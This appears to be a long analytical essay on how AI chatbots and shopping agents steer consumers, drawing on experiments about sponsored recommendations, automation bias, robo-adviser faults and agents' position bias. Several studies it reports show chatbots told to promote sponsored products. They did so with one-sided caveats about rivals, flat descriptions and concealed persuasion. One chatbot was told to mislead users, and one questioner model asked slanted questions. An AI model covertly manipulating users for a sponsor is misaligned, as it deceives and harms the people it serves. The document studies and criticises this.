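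The loan figures may overstate how often chatbots promoted the lenders. Maier and colleagues had a program search for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 replies and put this kind of error below 2 percent, but that sample is too small to establish such a low rate. Even if none of the 30 was a miscount, the true error rate could be close to 10 percent. The result would still be very bad after such a correction. However, the system prompt in this task explicitly told the chatbot to promote the lenders, so the result measures whether models refuse a bad instruction more than whether they act on a hint.

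The exact rates are sensitive to errors in the test software and to changes in the models. In the first attempt at the flight task, the judging model used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded this as "unclear", and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7 percent. Another error let the judge read the chatbot's private reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. Concealment then came out at 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original paper. Both errors made sponsored chatbots look better behaved. Models also change under the same name. Wu and colleagues' results imply that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent in the replication, and Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had retrained it in between. Neither figure reliably predicts how a chatbot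 released since then will behave.

### Asking for a table first

Maier and colleagues also tested four things users might say to protect themselves. The most effective was a request, about thirty tokens long, for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. It cut the share of sponsored picks from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent on the open-weight models, and from 53.0 percent to zero on the two OpenAI models.

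The result is surprising because developers train chatbots to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's. Presumably the request for a table worked because it didn't conflict with the operator's instructions. Nothing in the system prompt ruled out a table, and once a table shows similar flights at $1,350 and $600, it is hard to recommend the more expensive one. An operator could try to prevent this by telling the chatbot to avoid tables or leave out prices, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

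A table also covers only the options that the chatbot has. Here there were two flights, and the better one was always among them. If a hotel site has already dropped the cheap hotels from its list, even a neutral table would compare only the expensive ones. Asking for a table is free and worth doing because it protects travellers against biased descriptions, but it does little about bias in which options are included.

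Maier and colleagues also propose price-comparison sites as a defence. These could help people spot an overpriced flight, though Trivago's record suggests checking more than one site. Neither remedy helps the person in financial distress. Comparing three payday lenders would show which is cheapest, but the person may need to hear that a payday loan is a bad idea.

### The e-book experiment

These studies measure what chatbots write, but people might ignore it. To test whether they do, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to keep.

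The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles at an average price of $7.40. Software secretly marked one book in five as sponsored, at random, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest on average, and people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, toward which books. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

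| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
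| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The most informative comparison is between the two unlabelled chatbots in the second and third rows. They had the same interface and put sponsored books in the same places, differing only in the instruction to persuade. That instruction raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8 to 61.2 percent. If it put nobody off choosing a sponsored book, it persuaded 47 percent of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one. The five models did not differ significantly.

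Salvi and colleagues put more emphasis on the comparison with the search page, in which chatbots nearly tripled the rate, but that ratio is less reliable. A result's position hardly mattered on their search page, though it mattered a good deal on Expedia's. Each results page listed only ten books, and people choosing a single free book may well have read the whole list. On a shopping site with hundreds of results, paid placement would probably do better than 22.4 percent, and the chatbot's lead over it would be smaller.

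None of the five arrangements reproduces the ads in ChatGPT, which appear below the answer and, under OpenAI's rule, must not change its wording. The persuading chatbot is closer to what a shop could build, because a shop that installs an AI assistant writes its system prompt and knows which products make the most money.

### Labels in the chat

In the labelled version, the researchers told participants beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. More than half of the participants still chose a promoted book.

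With labels, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. The margins of error are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to no reduction. The comparison is also limited because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February. But even a 12-point reduction would leave 49 percent of people choosing a sponsored book, nearly twice the rate for the neutral chatbot.

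The chatbots also promoted sponsored books just as hard with the labels as without them. In some conversations, they presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

It looks odd that the detection score reached only 35.1 percent when the answer was printed beside each book. Part of the explanation may lie in the question, which asked about bias. Someone who saw the labels and took them for ordinary advertising could honestly say that the chatbot had not seemed biased, and would then score zero. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar, that people registered the label but did not connect it with what the chatbot was saying. A label marks a book as paid for. It doesn't mark the sentence three lines further down that calls a rival book slow in the middle, and the payment may lie behind that sentence too. (Labels have wider problems, which are not peculiar to chatbots.)

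### Playing down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues classified the techniques the chatbots used and compared how often each one appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. Without concealment or labels, the chatbots used superlatives 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, linked these books to the user's stated tastes 65 points more often, and embellished their merits 43 points more often. Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

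The chatbots added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

One-sided caveats and flat descriptions were the techniques most strongly associated with success. After controlling for the other techniques, conversations with one-sided caveats were about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for tailoring the pitch to the user's tastes. Praise had no significant association with success.

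The caveats may not have caused the higher compliance, because the chatbots chose their techniques as they went. A user who sounded undecided could have prompted the chatbot to go through the drawbacks of each rival, and would have been easier to persuade anyway. The effect of praise is also unclear, because nearly every sponsored book was praised, which leaves too few conversations without praise to compare. An experiment that assigned techniques at random could settle both questions.

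If the association is causal, this kind of steering will be hard to detect. An investigator can search a reply for gushing language or false statements, but a true, discouraging remark about a rival book is much harder to recognize as steering. It looks unfair only once the investigator notices that the chatbot made no such remarks about the sponsored books. This fits Klenk's account of manipulation well, since the chatbot mentions the drawback because the rival book isn't sponsored, regardless of whether the drawback would matter to this reader.

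### How many people noticed

Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot said they had noticed any bias. Most people had apparently never asked themselves whether the chatbot was selling something. Those who did notice bias were usually right about its direction, as 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

When the chatbots were told to conceal their persuasion, the share of people who noticed it fell to 14.6 percent. Salvi and colleagues call this combination of influence and near-invisibility the most worrying of the five. But concealment also reduced the sponsor's gains. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 points and the detection score by 14, while concealed persuasion raised them by 14 and 6. Either way, the sponsor gained about 2.4 points of sales for each point of detection. The chatbots seem to have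 hidden their persuasion mainly by doing less of it. Their caveats and tailoring were less lopsided, and most of the difference in how much they wrote about sponsored and unsponsored books disappeared. An operator that feared exposure might still choose the concealed version, because a few complaints can be enough to start an investigation.

Detection might also improve with practice. Each participant had one session of about eleven minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who used the same shopping assistant every week might become suspicious of it or come to trust it more. The weekly-choices arithmetic suggests that they would learn little from results alone, but the wording of a sales pitch is easier to learn to recognise than a slightly lower success rate.

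### Whether people minded

Before the researchers explained the experiment, each participant could swap the book they had chosen for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the five groups, including between people who had talked to a persuading chatbot and those who had not.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. "Conviction" seems a strong word, because about two people in three would trade their book for a dollar, and nearly everyone in a pilot took $2. The result does show that the persuasion didn't leave people with books they valued less than usual. But hardly anybody in the experiment valued any of the books very much, and people are presumably easier to steer when they don't much care. Someone choosing a holiday hotel or a loan has more reason to resist and can look things up elsewhere, which the researchers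 had asked participants not to do.

On the other hand, because the experiment marked books at random, the chatbots often had to promote one that didn't particularly suit the reader. A real advertiser would target people already inclined to buy, and might do better.

Participants then learned which books had been sponsored and could choose again. Most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again. In each group that had used a chatbot that tried to persuade them, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search group, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels and a warning from the start, so the full explanation must have given them information that the labels had not.

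Disclosure can hurt operators too. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and co-authors in which people trusted an AI less, and thought it less neutral, when an ad disclosure accompanied a product they had asked for. They also cite a survey in which 27 percent of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said that ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. OpenAI reported in March that the ads in ChatGPT had not affected its own measures of consumer trust. It didn't publish the measures, but the report is plausible for ads that stay in a box below the answer.

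## Why people accept recommendations that are wrong

A chatbot with no sponsors can still tell a traveller that a Lisbon hotel has a lift when it has only stairs. Photographs on the hotel's website may reveal the mistake, but a traveller who already has an answer may not check them.

A traveller who books that hotel acts on a wrong recommendation, which is one form of automation bias. The other form is missing a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a driver who expects a navigation app to announce closed streets misses a road-closure sign. People may overlook this second form when they shop. A chatbot that describes a hotel's rooms, price and breakfast without mentioning the nightclub next door implies that there is no such problem.

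### The flight simulator experiment

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on both forms. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the same design in more detail.

Eighty students did simplified flying tasks on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction on six.

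| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row is the strongest evidence of bias. Both groups saw the same gauges and the same six events, so ordinary inattention can't explain why the group with the aid missed so many more. The aid was still worth having, because it was right far more often than wrong.

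The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They put it at about 82 percent, when the aid was 94 percent reliable at announcing events. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Adding a second person didn't solve the problem. In a later experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, 51 percent of them missed at least one of six unannounced events.

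Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other signs of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

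### Attention and expertise

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such errors to where people direct their attention. They found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The students' joystick needed constant attention, while an aid monitored the gauges. Shifting attention away from the gauges was therefore sensible most of the time, and it seemed more sensible after each correct announcement.

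This helps explain why the problem affects experts as well as novices. A pilot can interpret a temperature gauge far better than a student can, but that doesn't help if the pilot doesn't look at it. Experts have also seen the system be right many more times, and they tend to have more to do.

The account fits shopping less well, because someone choosing a hotel rarely has to handle other demanding tasks at the same time, as a pilot does. A shopper may skip a check to save time or because nothing suggests it is needed. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of these errors and lead them to favour remedies, such as training, that address only some of those causes. As a measure, overreliance is only a count of the wrong outputs people accept.

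### Choosing a car with AI search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used a task much closer to shopping to test how people cope with errors. They asked 90 Americans to imagine running an urban delivery service and make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a correct answer.

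Some participants used an ordinary search engine that returned links, and the others used an AI tool, running on GPT-3.5, that wrote a direct answer. The first four choices were between popular cars that the AI generally described correctly. The fifth involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task called for cargo space with the back seats folded down, but the AI tended to give the 4Runner's figure with the seats up, which made the roomier car look smaller.

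| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The 47 percent success rate overstates how careful people were. The AI's answer depended on how they worded the question, and 24 of the 51 people using it happened to get a correct answer and chose the right car. The other 27 got a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong car. None of them tried rewording the question or asking about one of the cars again. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong outputs accepted, was 100 percent.

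Most of the people who searched only once and got a wrong answer had pasted the whole question into the search box. The 11 people who made four or more searches all got accurate answers, possibly because they broke the problem into simpler questions. The AI users rated their results as reliable as the search-engine users rated theirs, so most of those who got wrong figures probably never realised it.

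The researchers chose the last car because the AI tool made an error about it, so the experiment does not show how often AI search is wrong. They also paid everyone a flat $4, so a wrong choice did not reduce anyone's pay. The AI tool dates from spring 2023 and gave no links to its sources. Current tools often provide links, but these help only people who open them. In an experiment by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, only 12 percent of people using ChatGPT visited other websites, compared with 73 percent of those using Google.

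That experiment is also good evidence that people can choose better while checking less. The institute's *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* reports that 1,503 Americans had to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks according to set criteria. Among those choosing a theme park, 59 percent of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39 percent of Google users, and the ChatGPT users were faster. Relying on an AI's answer works well when the answer is good, but the 27 people with the wrong cargo figure used much the same approach.

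### Marking the figures that might be wrong

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to give participants a reason to check the AI tool's answers. The tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given that number a probability of 50 percent or less when writing it. One version also coloured the more probable measurements green. As before, the AI's first answer was often wrong on the last of the three choices.

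With plain text, 26 percent of people chose the right car, compared with 53 percent with red marks and 58 percent with both colours. The marks worked mainly by making people search again. Among people who saw the marks and began with a question comparing both cars, 15 out of 31 asked a useful follow-up when the first answer was likely to be wrong, compared with 5 out of 24 when it was likely to be right. People rated the tool about as highly with the marks as without them, although the study was too small to rule out a modest drop in ratings.

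The experiment made it unusually easy to correct the error. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one in the last task, so asking again usually fixed the mistake. An ordinary chatbot may simply repeat it. A model can also assign a high probability to a false number, and a green mark would then make the error more convincing. Even in these favourable conditions, more than four people in ten still chose the wrong car. (Explanations, which operators often propose for the same purpose, raise separate problems.)

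### Medical advice from chatbots

People can also get a correct answer from a chatbot and fail to use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual method, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

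When the researchers gave them the full descriptions, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so 66 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the chatbot. Participants who used a chatbot included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5 percent of the time. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups were about equally good at deciding what to do.

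The first drop came partly from people leaving out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, people gave only part of the necessary information in their first message. The second drop came from people discarding good suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7 percent were correct, hardly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

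Overreliance can't be the main explanation for these results, because people who copied every suggestion would have named a relevant condition about twice as often. People had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, which can lead them to reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

Accepting bad advice could be disastrous. In one study, two participants sent chatbots very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's answer. Nobody in the study was ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully or question the advice harder. The chatbots are also old. But better medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the chatbots already answered most questions correctly when given the full description.

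### Wrong on purpose

In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately made the AI give wrong answers, which makes it easier to measure how people respond to errors. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

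People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Others could consult a chatbot that gave, at random, either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. They solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles for which the chatbot had the correct answer and 31.5 percent of those for which it had the wrong one. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7 percent of the time and wrong ones 79.8 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

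People followed correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, so they could detect some of the errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a gap of similar size with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Depending on the interface, people followed 68 to 77 percent of the correct advice and 56 to 65 percent of the wrong advice. Richer interfaces did not help them distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

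*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because their chatbot nearly always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the time without the chatbot and 6 percent of the time with it.

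In another of the experiments, people without the chatbot answered 28 percent of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, while those with it answered 10 percent correctly and rated their confidence at 76. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one raised the chatbot group's accuracy to 17 percent, partly because they consulted it less. The chatbot had the same effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know" when its answer appeared automatically, as answers do in search summaries.

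### When people distrust algorithms

Some older research seems to contradict this. Dietvorst and co-authors reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and co-authors reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. This preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's judgment and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

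People are more likely to keep accepting wrong recommendations if they don't find out that earlier ones were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four. Across four experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful chatbots 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 percent of the time. People who never learned the correct answers followed the helpful chatbots 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful ones 48 percent of the time.

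Even prompt feedback did not fully protect people. In the first experiment, 61 percent of those who had seen the chatbot be wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer to the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched anyway, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance.

These participants also could not tell why the chatbot kept giving wrong answers. On a 7-point scale, they rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9 as explanations, although the researchers had told the chatbot to mislead them. Someone who gets a bad recommendation from a hotel site likewise cannot tell whether the site made a mistake or recommended that hotel because it earned more from it.

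Most consumer recommendations resemble the version without feedback, since a traveller rarely learns which hotel would have been best. We therefore expect aversion mainly when mistakes quickly become obvious, such as when a navigation app directs someone to a dead end. Appreciation seems more likely when the error stays hidden and the alternative is another person's advice. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people followed chatbots 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

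But people who trust an adviser don't always act on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups, possibly because people hold firmer views about giving away money than about the cargo space of an SUV.

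### When checking is worth the trouble

Accepting a recommendation without checking it can be perfectly reasonable. Checking saves money on average only if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

Suppose that 2 percent of hotel recommendations are wrong, that ten minutes of checking would catch half of the errors, and that an error costs the traveller £100. Checking is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × £100 = £1. For a traveller who values their time at £15 an hour, those ten minutes cost £2.50, so it makes sense to book without checking. Checking would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than £250.

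A quicker check can be worthwhile when much less is at stake. Looking at a map for 30 seconds costs 12.5 pence at the same rate. If it also catches half of the errors, it is worth doing whenever a mistake would cost more than £12.50.

In the car experiment, ordinary search took 1.8 minutes longer than AI search, time worth 45 pence, and raised the chance of a correct choice on the last pair by 46 percentage points. If buying the wrong car costs £500, ordinary search is worth the time when more than about one question in 500 is as misleading as the 4Runner question. If the mistake costs only £5, about one question in five would have to be that misleading. These estimates ignore the small difference in accuracy on the first four pairs. Relying on AI search alone is therefore reasonable for a small purchase such as a toaster, but not for a car.

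By this standard, some of the experiments make people look more careless than they were. Shaw and Nave later offered participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people then rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20 percent. People could evidently catch more errors when they had a reason to try, but the incentive was still small. If the chatbot is wrong half the time and a person can solve about 46 percent of the puzzles alone, checking earns an average of less than 5 cents per puzzle, or about eight seconds' pay at $20 an hour.

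A desire to avoid effort can't explain the film experiments, because saying "I don't know" takes no effort. Those participants seem to have misjudged how reliable the chatbot was on that type of question. The mistake was understandable, because chatbots answer most everyday questions well and participants had no warning that film details were different. This is also the weak point of the calculation, which requires an error rate that the user usually doesn't know.

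The 27 people who chose the wrong SUV were overreliant, but it is harder to call them biased. They had just received four mostly reliable answers, had no money at stake, and saw nothing that contradicted the fifth. The case for bias is much stronger when people already have contrary evidence. The students had gauges they knew to be accurate, the pilots broke their own rule about engine fires, and Jones and colleagues' participants had just seen the chatbot fail four times.

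### Why better systems make errors harder to catch

As a system becomes more reliable, checking its recommendations becomes less worthwhile. If the hotel site's error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the ten-minute check is worth 10 pence instead of £1, and a mistake would have to cost more than £2,500 to justify checking. People who respond sensibly will check less and catch fewer of the errors that remain. Those errors may also be harder to recognise, because operators tend to fix the obvious ones first.

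People are also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a source with a good track record. When the fifth answer in Jones and colleagues' first experiment was false, people adopted it 96 percent of the time if the first four had been correct, compared with 71 percent if only two had been. The groups had only 24 and 21 people, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Making a system more reliable usually leaves people better off, but it can let more errors through if they check less carefully as a result. In a hypothetical example, a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its users catch 60 percent of the errors, so 40 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and go uncaught. If the operator halves the error rate to 5 percent but users relax and catch only 10 percent of the errors, 45 get through. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent instead would let through at most 10, even with no checking.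 An operator that measured only the error rate would count both changes as improvements.

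## How errors last, and what changes when software makes the purchase

When users don't catch an error, the operator has to find it, often with little help from them. If a booking site mistakenly drops a good hotel from its list, a traveller who books a worse one never sees the better one and so doesn't know to complain.

Travellers who do notice a mistake complain one at a time. Imagine a site that shows wrong walking distances for a few hundred hotels and misleads 5,000 travellers in a year. If one in twenty realises that the site was at fault, and one in ten of those complains, the operator gets 25 complaints, or about one a fortnight. Different employees will probably handle them, and to each employee the complaint looks like one unlucky guest. (The figures are invented.)

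A system that learns from past bookings can preserve an error after the operator has fixed its cause. Suppose bad price data ranks Hotel A above an equally good Hotel B for a month, and 60 people book A while 20 book B. The operator then corrects the prices, but if the system treats bookings as a sign of popularity, Hotel A stays first, and the next month's bookings seem to confirm its rank.

The operator can correct for this if it knows how much position matters. If first place brings three times as many bookings as second place, then a first-place hotel with 60 bookings and a second-place hotel with 20 are equally popular. To measure that factor reliably, the operator needs randomly ordered lists like Expedia's. The correction can't help a hotel that the site left out, because it has no bookings to adjust.

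Faults that raise revenue may last longest. Staff investigate a sudden fall in bookings, but they probably credit a sudden rise to a recent redesign. Suppose a site develops ten faults that cost it money and ten that make it money. If staff find eight of the first group and three of the second, nine faults remain, and seven of them favour the operator. This is only an argument, and testing it would require an operator's full record of its faults and how long each one lasted.

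There is better evidence about faults that cost the operator nothing.

### Two robo-advisers and their missed tax savings

Many robo-advisers offer tax-loss harvesting. The software sells an investment that has fallen in value, so the client can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys a similar one to keep the portfolio balanced. A client who pays 20 percent tax on gains saves $200 from a $1,000 loss. But under the US wash sale rule, the client can't use the loss that year if they buy the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days of the sale.

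A client can hardly tell whether the software does this well, because the account statement lists the sales it made but not the ones it should have made.

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts "to avoid any transactions that might trigger a wash sale". It had never programmed the software to do so, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). Wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in the service. They could happen when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when a client asked for a change. The order does not identify who first noticed the discrepancy.

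The harm was widespread but small. Wash sales made up about 2.3 percent of the losses Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016. In a statement quoted in *SEC Charges Wealthfront, Hedgeable With False Disclosures*, the company conceded that it had not made a proper disclosure and said the average client's annual harvest was 5.67 percent instead of 5.8 percent. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2018) described this case and one against a smaller firm, announced the same day, as its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers.

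Betterment's problems were more varied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes two design choices that the company did not properly disclose and two coding errors.

| What the software did | Period | Clients or accounts that lost out | Tax benefits lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned accounts every other trading day, while the company advertised daily scans | January 2016 to April 2019 | about 25,000 | $1.9 million | about $76 |
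| Skipped some harvests for clients who combined Betterment's portfolio with another manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | at least 3,200 | $1 million | about $310 |
| Left harvesting off for clients who had turned it on (two coding errors) | November 2015 to January 2019 | at least 700 | $1.1 million | about $1,570 |

The coding errors affected the fewest accounts but did by far the most damage to each. They are also the best evidence of how such faults are discovered. One switched off harvesting for more than 600 joint trust accounts for over two and a half years, until a client asked about it in June 2018. The other affected at least 150 accounts for almost three years, until an outside investment adviser asked about it in January 2019. The adviser had several clients on the platform and had asked earlier why the software was harvesting so little for them. Someone who can compare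 several accounts can more easily spot a missing harvest than a client who sees only their own.

Fixing the code did not make up for the other clients' past losses. After the joint trust inquiry, Betterment wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything and did not tell the other affected clients about the error. After the adviser's inquiry, it emailed the affected clients that they might have missed some harvests in 2018, although it knew the error went back to 2016. It credited some of them with about $28,600 in total.

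Betterment's engineers and the staff who checked its public statements did not talk to each other enough, which was part of the problem. A policy adopted in July 2017 required the compliance staff to consider whether software changes made any disclosure out of date, but the claim of daily scanning remained for almost two more years.

Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, which goes to the affected clients, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2023) says that an examination by its New York office prompted the investigation. Betterment (2023) said that the problems involved less than 1 percent of the losses it had harvested, and that it expected the median payout to be under $100. Both claims are compatible with the table, since most affected clients lost only a little from the less frequent scans.

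Betterment did not charge extra for harvesting, so the software's failure to do it did not reduce revenue. This makes the failure a weaker example than a fault that makes money, but it still went unnoticed for years in a heavily regulated business.

### When a second opinion repeats the mistake

A cautious user might check one chatbot's answer against another's. This helps less if the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

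Two chatbots might each be wrong 10 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hotel has a lift. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time. They therefore agree 82 percent of the time, and an answer they agree on has a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong.

Now suppose that when one chatbot is wrong, the other is wrong half the time. Both are then wrong in 5 percent of cases and right in 85 percent, so an answer they both give has a 5.6 percent chance of being wrong. The second opinion removes less than half of the risk. It also makes the user more confident, since the lift now appears in both answers.

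Chatbots can share mistakes because they read the same outdated web page or learned from much the same text. Some also share a design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) lists hundreds of models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and many with different names and makers use the same few designs, such as Llama and Qwen2. Two shopping assistants with different brands may have more in common than their design.

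Even models from rival companies can make the same mistakes if they get the same misleading evidence. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ask a simulated shopper one question about two products. A separate session of the model, which had no information that either product was sponsored, then recommended one. With neutral questions, it recommended the sponsored product in 40 percent of 40 test cases. When Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70 percent, and 12 of the simulated shoppers got a worse product.

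The trick works even when the shopper answers truthfully. Someone who cares most about sound might be asked only whether comfort or battery life matters more, answer "comfort", and get the more comfortable headphones. Li gave the same questions and answers to Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which made the same choice every time, including all 12 mistakes. A shopper who pasted the conversation into a second chatbot would have gained nothing, though one who started from scratch might have been asked a better question.

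The test used simple invented products and a deliberate attack. When Li merely told the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product, no choices changed.

### What shopping agents buy

A shopping agent is software that chooses a product and can also buy it. Its user may see only the order confirmation, while someone using a hotel site at least sees the second and third hotels on the list.

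Such agents are already widely available to the public. Amazon's Buy for Me buys from other companies' shops after the customer confirms the order details. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) report in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that Amazon's wider programme for showing outside shops' goods covers more than 100 million products, with tens of millions eligible for Buy for Me.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and asked three models to pick a good product for a typical person. They shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and badges across hundreds of trials in each of eight categories, so any consistent preference for a place on the page had to come from the model.

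Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply that an agent choosing among eight identical products would pick them at rates quite different from the 12.5 percent expected for each if position didn't matter.

| Model | Most favoured place | Chosen there | Least favoured place | Chosen there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
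| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

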